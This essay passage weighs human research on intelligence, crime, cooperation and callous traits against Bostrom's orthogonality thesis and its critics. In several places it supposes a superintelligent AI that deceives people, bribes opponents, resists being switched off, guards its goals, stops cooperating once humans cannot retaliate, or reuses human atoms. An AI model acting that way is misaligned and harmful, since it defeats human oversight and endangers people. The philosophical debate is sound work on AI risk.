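In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975 to convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Men with lower scores had more convictions across the whole range of ability. Among men with a full brother in the study, 6.6 percent had a violent conviction, and the convicted men had scored on average 0.72 standard deviations lower than the rest. The slope they calculated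 implies a risk of roughly 11 percent for a man one standard deviation below average, 5.5 percent for an average man and 2.5 percent for a man one standard deviation above.

This is the strongest evidence for the convergence claim so far, but bright boys also tend to grow up in more comfortable homes. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size only changed the slope from −0.19 to −0.18. Those are crude measures of a childhood, so the study also compared brothers. The slope was −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together and −0.10 between full brothers. If a man had a 5.5 percent risk of conviction, a full brother who scored one standard deviation higher would have a risk of about 3.7 percent.

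Some of that drop is an artifact. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so luck on the day of the test accounts for a larger share of the difference between them than between two strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that the slope between full brothers would have been between −0.14 and −0.17 if the test had ordinary reliability and family background had no influence. The actual slope is weaker, so family background explains part of the link between intelligence and violence, but probably less than half.

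Comparing brothers can't separate intelligence from other traits that differ between them. An impulsive young man may lose his temper more often and also do worse on a timed test. Genes could contribute to both. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* reports that in another study, of over a million Swedish men, the sons of men with criminal records had lower test scores, and that shared genes explained this better than anything the fathers had done.

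### Why clever people might avoid crime

In *Initiation into crime*, Galloway and Pudney (2011) followed Norwegian men born between 1977 and 1981 and calculated the risk of a first criminal charge at each age. At its peak, the risk was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest-scoring group than in the highest, depending on the crime. The gap was widest for theft and violence and narrowest for alcohol and drug offenses.

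Galloway and Pudney also built an economic model to show that such a gap could arise without any difference in conscience. In the model, a young man ignores the harm to the victim and compares what he would gain from a crime with the chance of getting caught and the damage a record would do to his future wages. Suppose a theft would bring in $1,000 and carries a 20 percent chance of getting caught. A man who would lose $3,000 in wages if caught has an expected loss of $600, so he steals. A man who would lose $10,000 has an expected loss of $2,000, so he doesn't.

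*No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, found that growing up in a poorer family did not itself make people more likely to be arrested for violence. This is at most weak evidence against the model, which depends on what young men expect to earn themselves rather than on their parents' incomes. The model also fits theft better than drunken fights.

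Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding the police. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result, and that less able offenders may be more truthful under questioning. But avoiding detection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If Norwegian men of all abilities had committed the same amount of crime, the police would have had to catch the least able offenders 6 to 17 times as often as the most able. Galloway and Pudney also cite a 1988 New Zealand study by Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva, who compared young people who admitted to similar offenses. Those known to the police were no less intelligent than those who had escaped notice, and both groups scored lower than young people who had not offended.

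Most of the crimes in these studies take little skill. The Swedish study counted only violence, and the Norwegian one left out economic offenses, including some white-collar crime, because there were too few to analyze. Neither study would have counted embezzlement, for example.

### Cooperation that pays

Cooperation in experiments is a higher standard for benevolence than staying out of court. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test, then sorted many of them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Within each group, pairs of students played the prisoner's dilemma for money. If both players cooperate, each gets 48 points, and if both defect, each gets 25. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12.

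After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each (4 × 48). If one player defects from the start and the partner then stops cooperating for good, the defector can expect only 125 (50 + 3 × 25).

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring group. Researchers in this field have found few differences between people that are this large.

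But the groups did not seem to differ in how much they cared about their partners. They gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The difference was that the lower-scoring players more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points and usually lost them many more. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it at the right moment. In another game, where nobody could gain even briefly by breaking an agreement, the two groups cooperated about equally.

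The researchers also lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent. Cooperation was then low in both groups, apart from one session of higher-scoring players, and Proto and colleagues concluded that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators". The payoffs may explain this result. For a player choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, a 75 percent chance of another round makes cooperating the better choice if the partner is more than 16 percent likely to follow the same cooperative plan. At 50 percent, the partner has to be more than 38 percent likely to follow it. A player who cooperated out of concern for the partner would have less reason to stop when another round became less likely.

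When the researchers mixed people of different abilities, the more able players did not seem to exploit the others, and everyone's earnings rose and converged. But those players did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed this information, and cooperation fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew the partners were less able. In a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

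### Giving when nothing comes back

Researchers can separate benevolence from good strategy by using games in which players have no future interaction to plan for. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who cannot influence the decision or respond to it. Strategic skill doesn't help here, so the amount people give should depend more on what they want.

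*Social preferences and cognitive reflection* describes an experiment that grouped people by their answers to short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) In the standard version of the dictator game, people who solved the puzzles were more selfish than those who gave the tempting answers.

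Other experiments have mixed results. American students with higher scores on the math part of the SAT, a college admission test, gave more in a dictator game, but those with higher college grades gave less. When students played a prisoner's dilemma only once, so that defecting was always more profitable, the more intelligent were more likely to defect. Economists sometimes treat generosity in such games as a mistake. *Gender differences in dictator giving* mentions the view that people who give a lot may have misunderstood the instructions. If so, brighter people would give less simply because they make fewer errors.

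Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* describes a study in which military enlistees with higher test scores were more likely to give to charity and vote. They also described themselves as more altruistic, and their incomes did not explain the difference. Charitable giving is better evidence of benevolence than a clean criminal record, because there is usually no penalty for not giving. Still, people may give partly to look good, and donating is less of a sacrifice for someone who is confident of earning the money back.

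### Intelligence and callous traits

Conduct depends on opportunity and risk as well as character, so another approach is to measure character itself. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three traits that involve little regard for other people: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a cold readiness to manipulate others. Two popular guesses about how these traits relate to intelligence are that clever people can be nastier because they get away with it, and that less clever people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in other ways.

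*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totaling 10,313 people and supported neither guess. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits lay between −.05 and .03, and none differed reliably from zero. A later review of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, also found almost no correlation for Machiavellianism and narcissism (both .02), and a slight negative one for psychopathy (−.075).

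That slight correlation came mainly from the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive behavior and crime. The interpersonal part, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, was unrelated to intelligence. This fits the crime records. More intelligent people seem to be better at controlling themselves and seeing what a crime would lead to, but on average just as willing to use other people.

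In the second review, the pooled original scores of 966 people from seven of the studies gave a correlation of −.32 between psychopathy and intelligence, though the result from the much larger set of studies is probably more trustworthy. By contrast, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* mentions a newer meta-analysis that did link Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Many of these studies also rely on people to admit their own worst traits. If clever manipulators are better at hiding theirs, the true correlations are less favorable to the convergence claim than the published ones.

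### Children who learn what others think

People who reason better about other minds may treat others better, but the same ability is also useful for deceiving people. Kohlberg thought that taking other people's perspectives was part of moral growth, and a child who can't tell that someone is upset will not comfort them.

Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). "Theory of mind" means understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the researcher wasn't looking. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to. A child could keep the candy only by pointing to the empty cup,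 and a child with ten candies won a favorite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children, aged about three, who pointed to the correct cup all ten times.

Over six sessions, one of the experiment's two programs taught children about beliefs and the other taught them about quantities. In the first program, for example, a child saw that a pencil box held something other than pencils and had to work out what a person who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Children in this program became more likely to lie about the candy than children in the other program, and the difference lasted for at least a month.

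These children had presumably wanted the sticker all along, and the training gave them a way to get it. The experiment shows that teaching a child to understand others can make the child better at pursuing a goal without making the goal kinder. It doesn't show that the children became worse people, since misleading an opponent in a hiding game isn't seriously wrong. Understanding others can serve kinder goals too, and Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) note that children who are better at it also tend to be more helpful and popular.

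In a 1999 study, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham read stories to 193 children aged 7 to 10 and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Children who led the bullying in their class scored higher than those who followed along, the victims, and the children who stood up for the victims. These skills are useful to ringleaders, who have to know what will hurt someone and which classmates will join in, but they may also have acquired the skills by leading a gang.

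This pattern doesn't hold at every age. Monks (2000) found no such advantage among younger bullies, who tended to be physically strong and unpopular. Callous adults also don't generally understand people better than other adults do. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a review of research on empathy, the ability to understand what others think and feel correlates at −.09 with Machiavellianism and −.23 with psychopathy. Skilled bullies are therefore not typical, but they show that a person can understand others very well and use that understanding to hurt them.

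### How much the chain predicts

These direct results can be compared with what moral reasoning alone would lead us to expect. Suppose that reasoning capacity correlates with moral reasoning at .40, which is generous given the results for the DIT, and that moral reasoning correlates with conduct at .20, about the average in the studies of behavior. If capacity affects conduct *only* through moral reasoning, the two correlations multiply:

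.40 × .20 = .08

An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, and fewer than one person in 700 scores that high. Someone with that IQ would be expected to behave only 0.24 standard deviations better than average (3 × .08). About 40 percent of people with that IQ would still behave worse than the average person.

The table compares this with the direct measurements. In the Swedish data, the gap between the groups was 0.72 standard deviations, but the correlation is only .18 because so few of the men had a conviction. The third row shows that correlation reduced in proportion to the weaker slope between full brothers.

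| Measure | Correlation with ability | Prediction at IQ 145, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct, through moral reasoning only | .08 | 0.24 |
| No violent conviction | .18 | 0.54 |
| No violent conviction, reduced for family background | .09 | 0.27 |
| Low psychopathy | .075 | 0.23 |
| Low Machiavellianism | −.024 | −0.07 |

The near match between the first and third rows is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. It doesn't mean that moral reasoning explains why brighter brothers have fewer convictions, because the same .09 also has to include the effects of self-control and better job prospects.

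All of these figures would change if researchers could fully allow for detection, income and measurement error.

*Detection* makes the direct correlation too high if clever offenders escape conviction more often. It also affects the chain's second link, the .20 correlation with reoffending. Replacing that figure with the correlation for self-reported crimes (.32) or official records (.09) gives a chained correlation of .13 or .04.

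*Income* can produce good behavior that has nothing to do with benevolence. If ability correlated with earnings at .30, and earnings with a clean record at .30, this route would contribute .09 to the direct correlation. Income may also inflate the chain's estimate, because education tends to raise both moral reasoning scores and earnings. If .05 of the second link were due to income, the estimate would fall to .06.

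*Measurement error*, by contrast, usually makes a real relationship look weaker, because the mistakes are random. Galloway and Pudney show that a test with a reliability of .81 makes the effect of ability look about 10 percent smaller than it is, because the square root of .81 is .90. If the measure of conduct had the same reliability, correcting for error in both measures would raise the Swedish correlation from .18 to .22. The correction is larger for the chain from intelligence to moral reasoning to conduct, because moral reasoning is in both links and the error in measuring it counts twice. The corrected links would be about .49 and .25, which multiply to .12. Even with that correction, a person with an IQ of 145 would be expected to behave only 0.37 standard deviations better than average.

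### Beyond the human range

The downward slope for violent crime can't be extended in a straight line to a mind far more intelligent than any human, because the line fails well before that. With a correlation of .18 and a conviction rate of 6.6 percent, a straight line predicts that no man with an IQ of about 123 will have a violent conviction, and that the rate at an IQ of 145 will be about minus 6.5 percent. Frisell and colleagues avoided this by fitting a curve that can never reach zero, which implies a rate of about 0.4 percent at an IQ of 145. The line and the curve are similar near the average IQ, where most of the men are, but very different at the extremes, where there are few men to show which is right.

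Even among humans, researchers don't fully agree on the shape of the relationship between intelligence and offending. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Joseph Schwartz and colleagues studied nearly all Finnish men born in 1987, a group of more than 20,000 according to Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. They found a mostly linear relationship, with some signs of curvature at the very lowest and highest levels of ability. In *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, Mears and Cochran (2013) used American data and found less offending at both ends than in the middle. They also warned that differences in social class may prevent any statistical method from isolating the effect of intelligence.

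A machine that outperformed every human would also have no definite place on the IQ scale. Psychologists assign IQ scores by ranking people against one another, so a score of 145 means doing better than all but about one person in 740. Nobody could say whether the machine was 5 or 50 standard deviations above average, so there would be no value to put into the equation.

Even with a better scale, the line would hold only while its causes stayed the same. Children grow about 6 centimeters a year between the ages of 5 and 10, and extending that rate to age 30 would give a height of about 2.5 meters. Intelligent people seem to avoid crime partly because they have careers to lose, and those who cooperate do so partly because their partners can retaliate. Both reasons depend on their being roughly as powerful as the people around them.

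In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned a player 192 points over an average game, against 125 for defecting, because the partner could answer one defection with another. If the partner were too weak to retaliate and had to keep cooperating, a player who defected every time would earn 200. A purely strategic player would then defect, leaving the partner with 12 points a round, and only a player who cared about the partner would give up the extra eight points.

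## What the human evidence implies for the orthogonality thesis

More intelligent people behave somewhat better on average, but some very intelligent people behave appallingly. Critics of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis tend to cite the average, and its supporters tend to cite the exceptions. These observations bear on different claims, and both are weaker evidence about machines than either side would like.

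### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. His thesis is that an agent could exist at almost any point on it. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at getting what one wants. Many philosophers mean more than that by "rationality", and Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit to show the difference. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points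 out that the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants. A machine that wants only paperclips might also be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be dangerous to anyone in its way.

The thesis also fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral fact without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them.

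In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. Setting aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, he claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. He argues that anyone who denies this has to believe that nobody could ever build an efficient system to pursue certain goals, even if a whole society badly wanted to and had a million years to try.

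Armstrong's best argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a much less capable program whose only goal is to produce paperclips. The program lists the actions it could take, uses the oracle to predict the result of each, and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system is superintelligent, and its only goal is still to produce paperclips.

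A critic could reply that a superintelligent oracle would recognize the program's purpose and refuse to help. The argument therefore assumes that a system can predict the world extremely well without caring what happens in it. That seems likely, since a computer can forecast floods accurately without caring whether anyone drowns. But predicting everything that people might do is a much bigger task than predicting floods, and some critics think it requires some moral sensitivity.

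### One villain and many averages

Armstrong also appeals to the range of human goals. He argues that if anyone has ever had a particular goal, engineers who could build a machine as intelligent as a human could give it that goal, most simply by digitally copying that person's brain. His examples of intelligent people with very different ethics include Darwin, whom he considers a humanitarian, and Shirō Ishii, the army microbiologist who directed Japan's lethal wartime experiments on prisoners.

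A single counterexample such as Ishii refutes the claim that all capable reasoners converge on benevolence, however rare such people are. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good conduct would not refute the claim that a capable and uncaring mind is possible, because it would still allow exceptions.

But Ishii's case only partly supports the orthogonality thesis. He was very intelligent by human standards, but a critic can say that a far more intelligent mind would have seen what was wrong with his experiments. His goals were also ordinary human ones, such as professional success and military victory. His case shows that high intelligence can be combined with callousness, while the thesis makes the much broader claim that it can be combined with almost any goal.

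Averages matter for estimating how likely a capable mind is to be benevolent. The possibility of a dangerous superintelligence doesn't show that one is likely, just as a fair coin could land heads 50 times in a row but almost certainly won't. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" may conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous, because only a tiny share of all possible goals are compatible with human survival.

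According to the essay, Armstrong's wording is partly to blame for this. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which readers could easily take to mean that all goals are about equally likely. He doesn't seem to have meant that, because he also expects the people who build AI to aim for a narrow range of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

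### Whether learning facts requires caring about people

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to expect intelligence and moral sensitivity to develop together. His argument starts with infants and runs roughly like this:

1. To get what she needs, an infant has to predict what happens around her, and the most important things around her are people.
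2. She can't predict people well if she assumes they see and want what she does, so she has to learn to represent their goals and beliefs as they are.
3. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable. If she waited for proof, she would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust.
4. Most of what humans can do depends on language and shared knowledge, which exist only because people are usually honest and cooperative with one another.
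5. Moral sensitivity draws on these same abilities, so removing it from a highly intelligent mind would probably damage the mind's intelligence too.

Railton supports the fourth step by saying that a two-year-old child working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, and that the enormous later gap comes from people working together and learning from one another. He says self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

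He also cites evidence that psychopaths' lack of concern for others comes with intellectual deficits in attention and foresight. Machiavellian people are a harder case for him, because they can be intelligent and successful. He answers that they succeed by exploiting a community of mostly honest people and couldn't build such a community themselves.

Dung argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that a mind needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Railton comes closer to this than the other critics but, as Dung notes, claims only that morality would be hard to separate from high intelligence, which is a claim about what is likely.

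The weak point is the move to the fifth step. An agent that predicts people well has to represent their goals, but it doesn't have to give those goals any weight in its own decisions. The three-year-olds who learned about other people's beliefs, for example, used what they had learned to win more candy. Railton treats both representing people's goals and giving them weight as part of moral sensitivity, but his account of prediction explains only why an agent would represent them.

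His points about trust and cooperation give an agent a reason to treat others well, but only while it depends on them. Armstrong expects a machine that is good at cooperating to stop once cooperation no longer serves its goals. A machine could also learn a great deal from what people have already written, without needing anyone's continued goodwill. It would then be like Railton's Machiavellians, who benefit from a community they couldn't have created.

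Railton thinks a superintelligent machine would find humans more useful as partners than as servants. That may be true as long as humans can do something useful that the machine can't do itself with fewer resources.

### Minds that can question their goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for the danger of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people warn that a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine something like a human mind but much better at everything. But when they say intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only the ability to find ways to reach a goal someone else has set. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined in one argument.

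They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the army should be trying to do, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

A vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go would have to think beyond the board to be dangerous. It might realize that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work this out could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the two kinds of realization.

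Dung replies that understanding what is right does not entail caring about it. A machine that wants only to win at Go may be able to ask whether that is a worthwhile goal, and may even answer correctly. But it has no motive to change, because it would win fewer games if it cared about other things. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you consider whether to stop wanting that, you will notice that you might then join the other side, which would be bad for your team.

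In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) adds that being able to consider a statement is different from being able to accept it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. Whether it should accept that keeping promises is "better" than breaking them depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the statement may well be false. If it means "makes people happier", the machine can agree that the statement is true without changing its behavior.

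The rule that an agent will protect its goals has exceptions. In one of Häggström's stories, a more powerful AI captures a machine that wants paperclips and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, the captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

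Bostrom describes a less dramatic exception, in which an agent whose goals others can inspect may get better deals by making itself really care about keeping its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) therefore distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment, while the weak version requires this in only one. Pressure from others could make the strong version false, and might even push capable machines toward decent goals. But that would depend on how powerful the others were and what they wanted, not on better moral reasoning.

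### Humans who change what they want

The obvious objection to Dung is that humans revise their final goals. People leave gangs and religious orders, and some give up lucrative careers after deciding that money isn't worth it. Müller and Cannon take it as established that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. If intelligent humans do this, a machine that reasons better might do it more.

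Dung responds that the real final goals of humans may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Dung also responds that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines even if they aren't in people.

The response that only drives count as final goals is unconvincing. Hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a political cause, so the drive for food did not ultimately govern their behavior. If the response were right, a mother's concern for her child would also have to be a means to something else, which is hard to believe of a mother who would die for her child.

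Defenders of the thesis also risk making it true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By that reasoning, no example of a changed goal could count against the thesis. Häggström later conceded that his answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that minds with fixed final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

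A better explanation is that people often don't know what they want. Häggström thinks humans try out different purposes in life because they can't see their own goals clearly, which also makes them easy to influence. His closest human equivalent to the paperclip machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose. Bostrom adds that people's goals can conflict, so someone may give one up to be more consistent. People may also want to become a different kind of person. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

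These explanations cover many cases in which people seem to reason their way to new goals. A gang member who leaves the gang when his daughter is born, for example, probably already cared about his family. But the explanations are hard to test, because anyone can claim after the fact that the person already had a hidden wish to change.

Human goal revision shows that a mind can be intelligent without guarding its goals the way Dung's machine would. Dung's argument works best for a machine with one definite goal, and Aaronson doubts that powerful AIs will have one. He points out that it's already unclear whether ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next word, both or neither. A machine with several vague goals might well revise them.

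It's less clear that a machine able to revise its goals would improve them. People also talk themselves into fanaticism, and they judge a possible new goal partly by what they already care about. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, imagines an agent's goals changing over time and asks which goals it could end up with. It could end up with almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one set if all reasoners converge. There could also be a limited number of possible outcomes, in which case a machine's designers would need to give it initial goals close enough to a good one. Humans start out with much the same drives and still settle on very different goals, which counts against a single outcome, though a believer in convergence can say that nobody has lived long enough to reach it.

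### From moral truth to moral motivation

Dung's machine ignores morality because morality does nothing for its existing goals. Some philosophers would reply that moral truths are not like other facts, because nobody can fully recognize that an act is wrong and remain indifferent. Häggström sets out what would have to be true for this to make a superintelligence moral:

1. There are objective moral truths (*moral realism*).
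2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of *moral internalism*).

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all of it is true, but accepts that if it is, most of his defense of the orthogonality thesis fails.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, makes a weaker version of the argument that uses tendencies instead of guarantees. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they will tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong tends to stop agents from doing it, so the essay concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a moderate tendency at each step can leave almost no tendency overall, as with the chain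 of human correlations.

Each premise has substantial support among specialists. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65 percent of the specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Forty-one percent accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 45 percent favored the opposite view. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (.65 × .41). Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

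Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung therefore grants his opponents a stronger version of internalism, which says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right *necessarily* has a reason or some motivation to do it.

He argues that even this does not make a superintelligence safe, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists allow that there could be someone like Dung's amoralist, who understands ethics but isn't moved by it. They say that when she writes "lying is wrong", she isn't sincerely judging that it is. She may be using "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Likewise, strong internalism allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. It implies only that the superintelligence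 had not made a sincere moral judgment.

This is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive benevolence from the meaning of the word "judgment". It doesn't refute Häggström's third premise, because that premise says that moral knowledge will in fact change what an intelligent agent does. Someone might hold that understanding what agony is like includes seeing a reason to prevent it, and that a mind without this understanding is missing a fact about the world. If so, Dung's amoralist lacks knowledge as well as motivation, and she might gain both if she were more intelligent.

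But anyone who says this has to explain why a machine would need that kind of understanding. A machine may be able to predict what people in pain will do, or what they will call wrong, just from knowing how they behave. Bostrom similarly says that a machine could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. The understanding would also have to motivate the machine strongly, since a weak wish to do right could lose out to a strong wish for paperclips.

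The central disagreement is whether reason can create a motive that doesn't depend on what an agent already wants. Dung and Häggström assume it can't, while Kantians think it can. Human evidence can't settle this, because everyone who has ever been moved by a moral argument already cared about something. It does show that humans can know what is right without caring much about it, as with the children who knew they should share their stickers but kept them, and the psychopaths whose moral judgment was nearly normal.

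Even if the whole Tall Order is true, humans might not benefit. Bostrom has considered what would happen if the objectively correct morality told agents to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so it would reuse their atoms. Such a machine would be moral, and perhaps benevolent, since it would care about welfare for its own sake.

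### The appeal to enlightenment

Aaronson objects that education has improved people's goals. If intelligence and goals were independent in practice, he argues, educating people would be good if they had good goals and dangerous if they didn't. This objection doesn't depend on a theory of what morality is.

Aaronson grants that there are exceptions. He says the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan and several other countries develop nuclear technology, had never learned how to build a bomb. Aaronson therefore proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality. Orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees, and he thinks the angle between intelligence and goals is large but smaller than that.

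The joke can be made exact by drawing two variables as arrows, so that the correlation between them is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A correlation of 0 corresponds to 90 degrees. In the Swedish data, the correlation between ability and having no violent conviction is .18, which corresponds to about 80 degrees. Adjusting for family background reduces the correlation to .09 and widens the angle to about 85 degrees. If goals in general are like this, Aaronson is right that the angle is less than 90 degrees, but it is so large that knowing someone's intelligence would help little in guessing how good their goals are.

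Aaronson would probably say that convictions are a poor measure of people's goals, and that we learn more from which side the best minds took when it mattered. He describes academics who supported the Nazis as mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. But Armstrong's list of immoral scientists includes two more exceptions: Philipp Lenard, who won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Oswald Teichmüller, a mathematician whose ideas are still in use. These examples can't show how common such people were, because both writers chose them to make a point.

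The argument about education has a more basic flaw, which is that education could improve people even if a machine could know everything and care about nobody. Students arrive at school with some sympathy for others and wanting their teachers and friends to think well of them. A history lesson about slavery can build on that sympathy by showing them people they had never thought about. The same lesson might give a machine without sympathy a lot of accurate information about slavery and what humans think of it.

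Aaronson finds it strange that a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal. This is strange by human standards, but people who study moral philosophy usually do so because they already care about the answers. A machine that studied it to deceive people would lack that interest.

### What transfers from humans to machines

Human data can't easily show whether reasoning produces concern for others or works on concern that is already there, because in either case people who reason better would tend to behave somewhat better.

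Suppose a gardener tests a fertilizer on a hundred plants and waters all of them every day. The plants that get more fertilizer grow taller. However many plants she tests this way, she can't conclude that the fertilizer would help a plant that got no water, and it might even harm one. To find out, she would have to test it on some plants without watering them.

Every human in the studies of reasoning and conduct has a body that gets hungry and feels pain, and a brain that evolved in a species whose members live in groups. They all survived years of helplessness because somebody looked after them, and they learned to speak from people who praised and scolded them. Researchers can adjust for income or schooling, which differ from person to person, but they can't adjust for conditions that everyone shares.

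The closest human examples of a reasoner with no concern for others are people who lack some of the usual concern, such as psychopaths and children with early damage to the prefrontal cortex. Normal intelligence doesn't seem to make up for what they lack, which suggests that reasoning needs some existing concern to build on. But they still have human drives, and many grew up among people who tried to teach them right from wrong. They also have problems with impulse control, which a machine may not have.

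Even if intelligence and kindness were strongly correlated in people, an engineer could not assume that a more intelligent machine would be kinder, because the machine might lack whatever makes reasoning lead to kindness in humans. Bostrom thinks that machines could be less like humans than aliens would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food and injury, and if it belonged to a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things.

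The same reasoning weakens the use of human villains as evidence about machines. People commit atrocities out of hatred, ambition, fear or loyalty to their own side, and these motives have the same evolutionary and social origins as kindness. Bostrom cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists drew the alien as if it would be attracted to humans. Anyone who expects a machine to crave revenge or enjoy domination because some clever humans do makes the same mistake.

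Ishii's case refutes the claim that all capable reasoners converge on benevolence, but it doesn't show what machines will be like or how many of them will be dangerous. A machine that closely copied a particular human brain would be an exception. It might inherit that person's goals, good or bad, although Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancing the brain could corrupt them.

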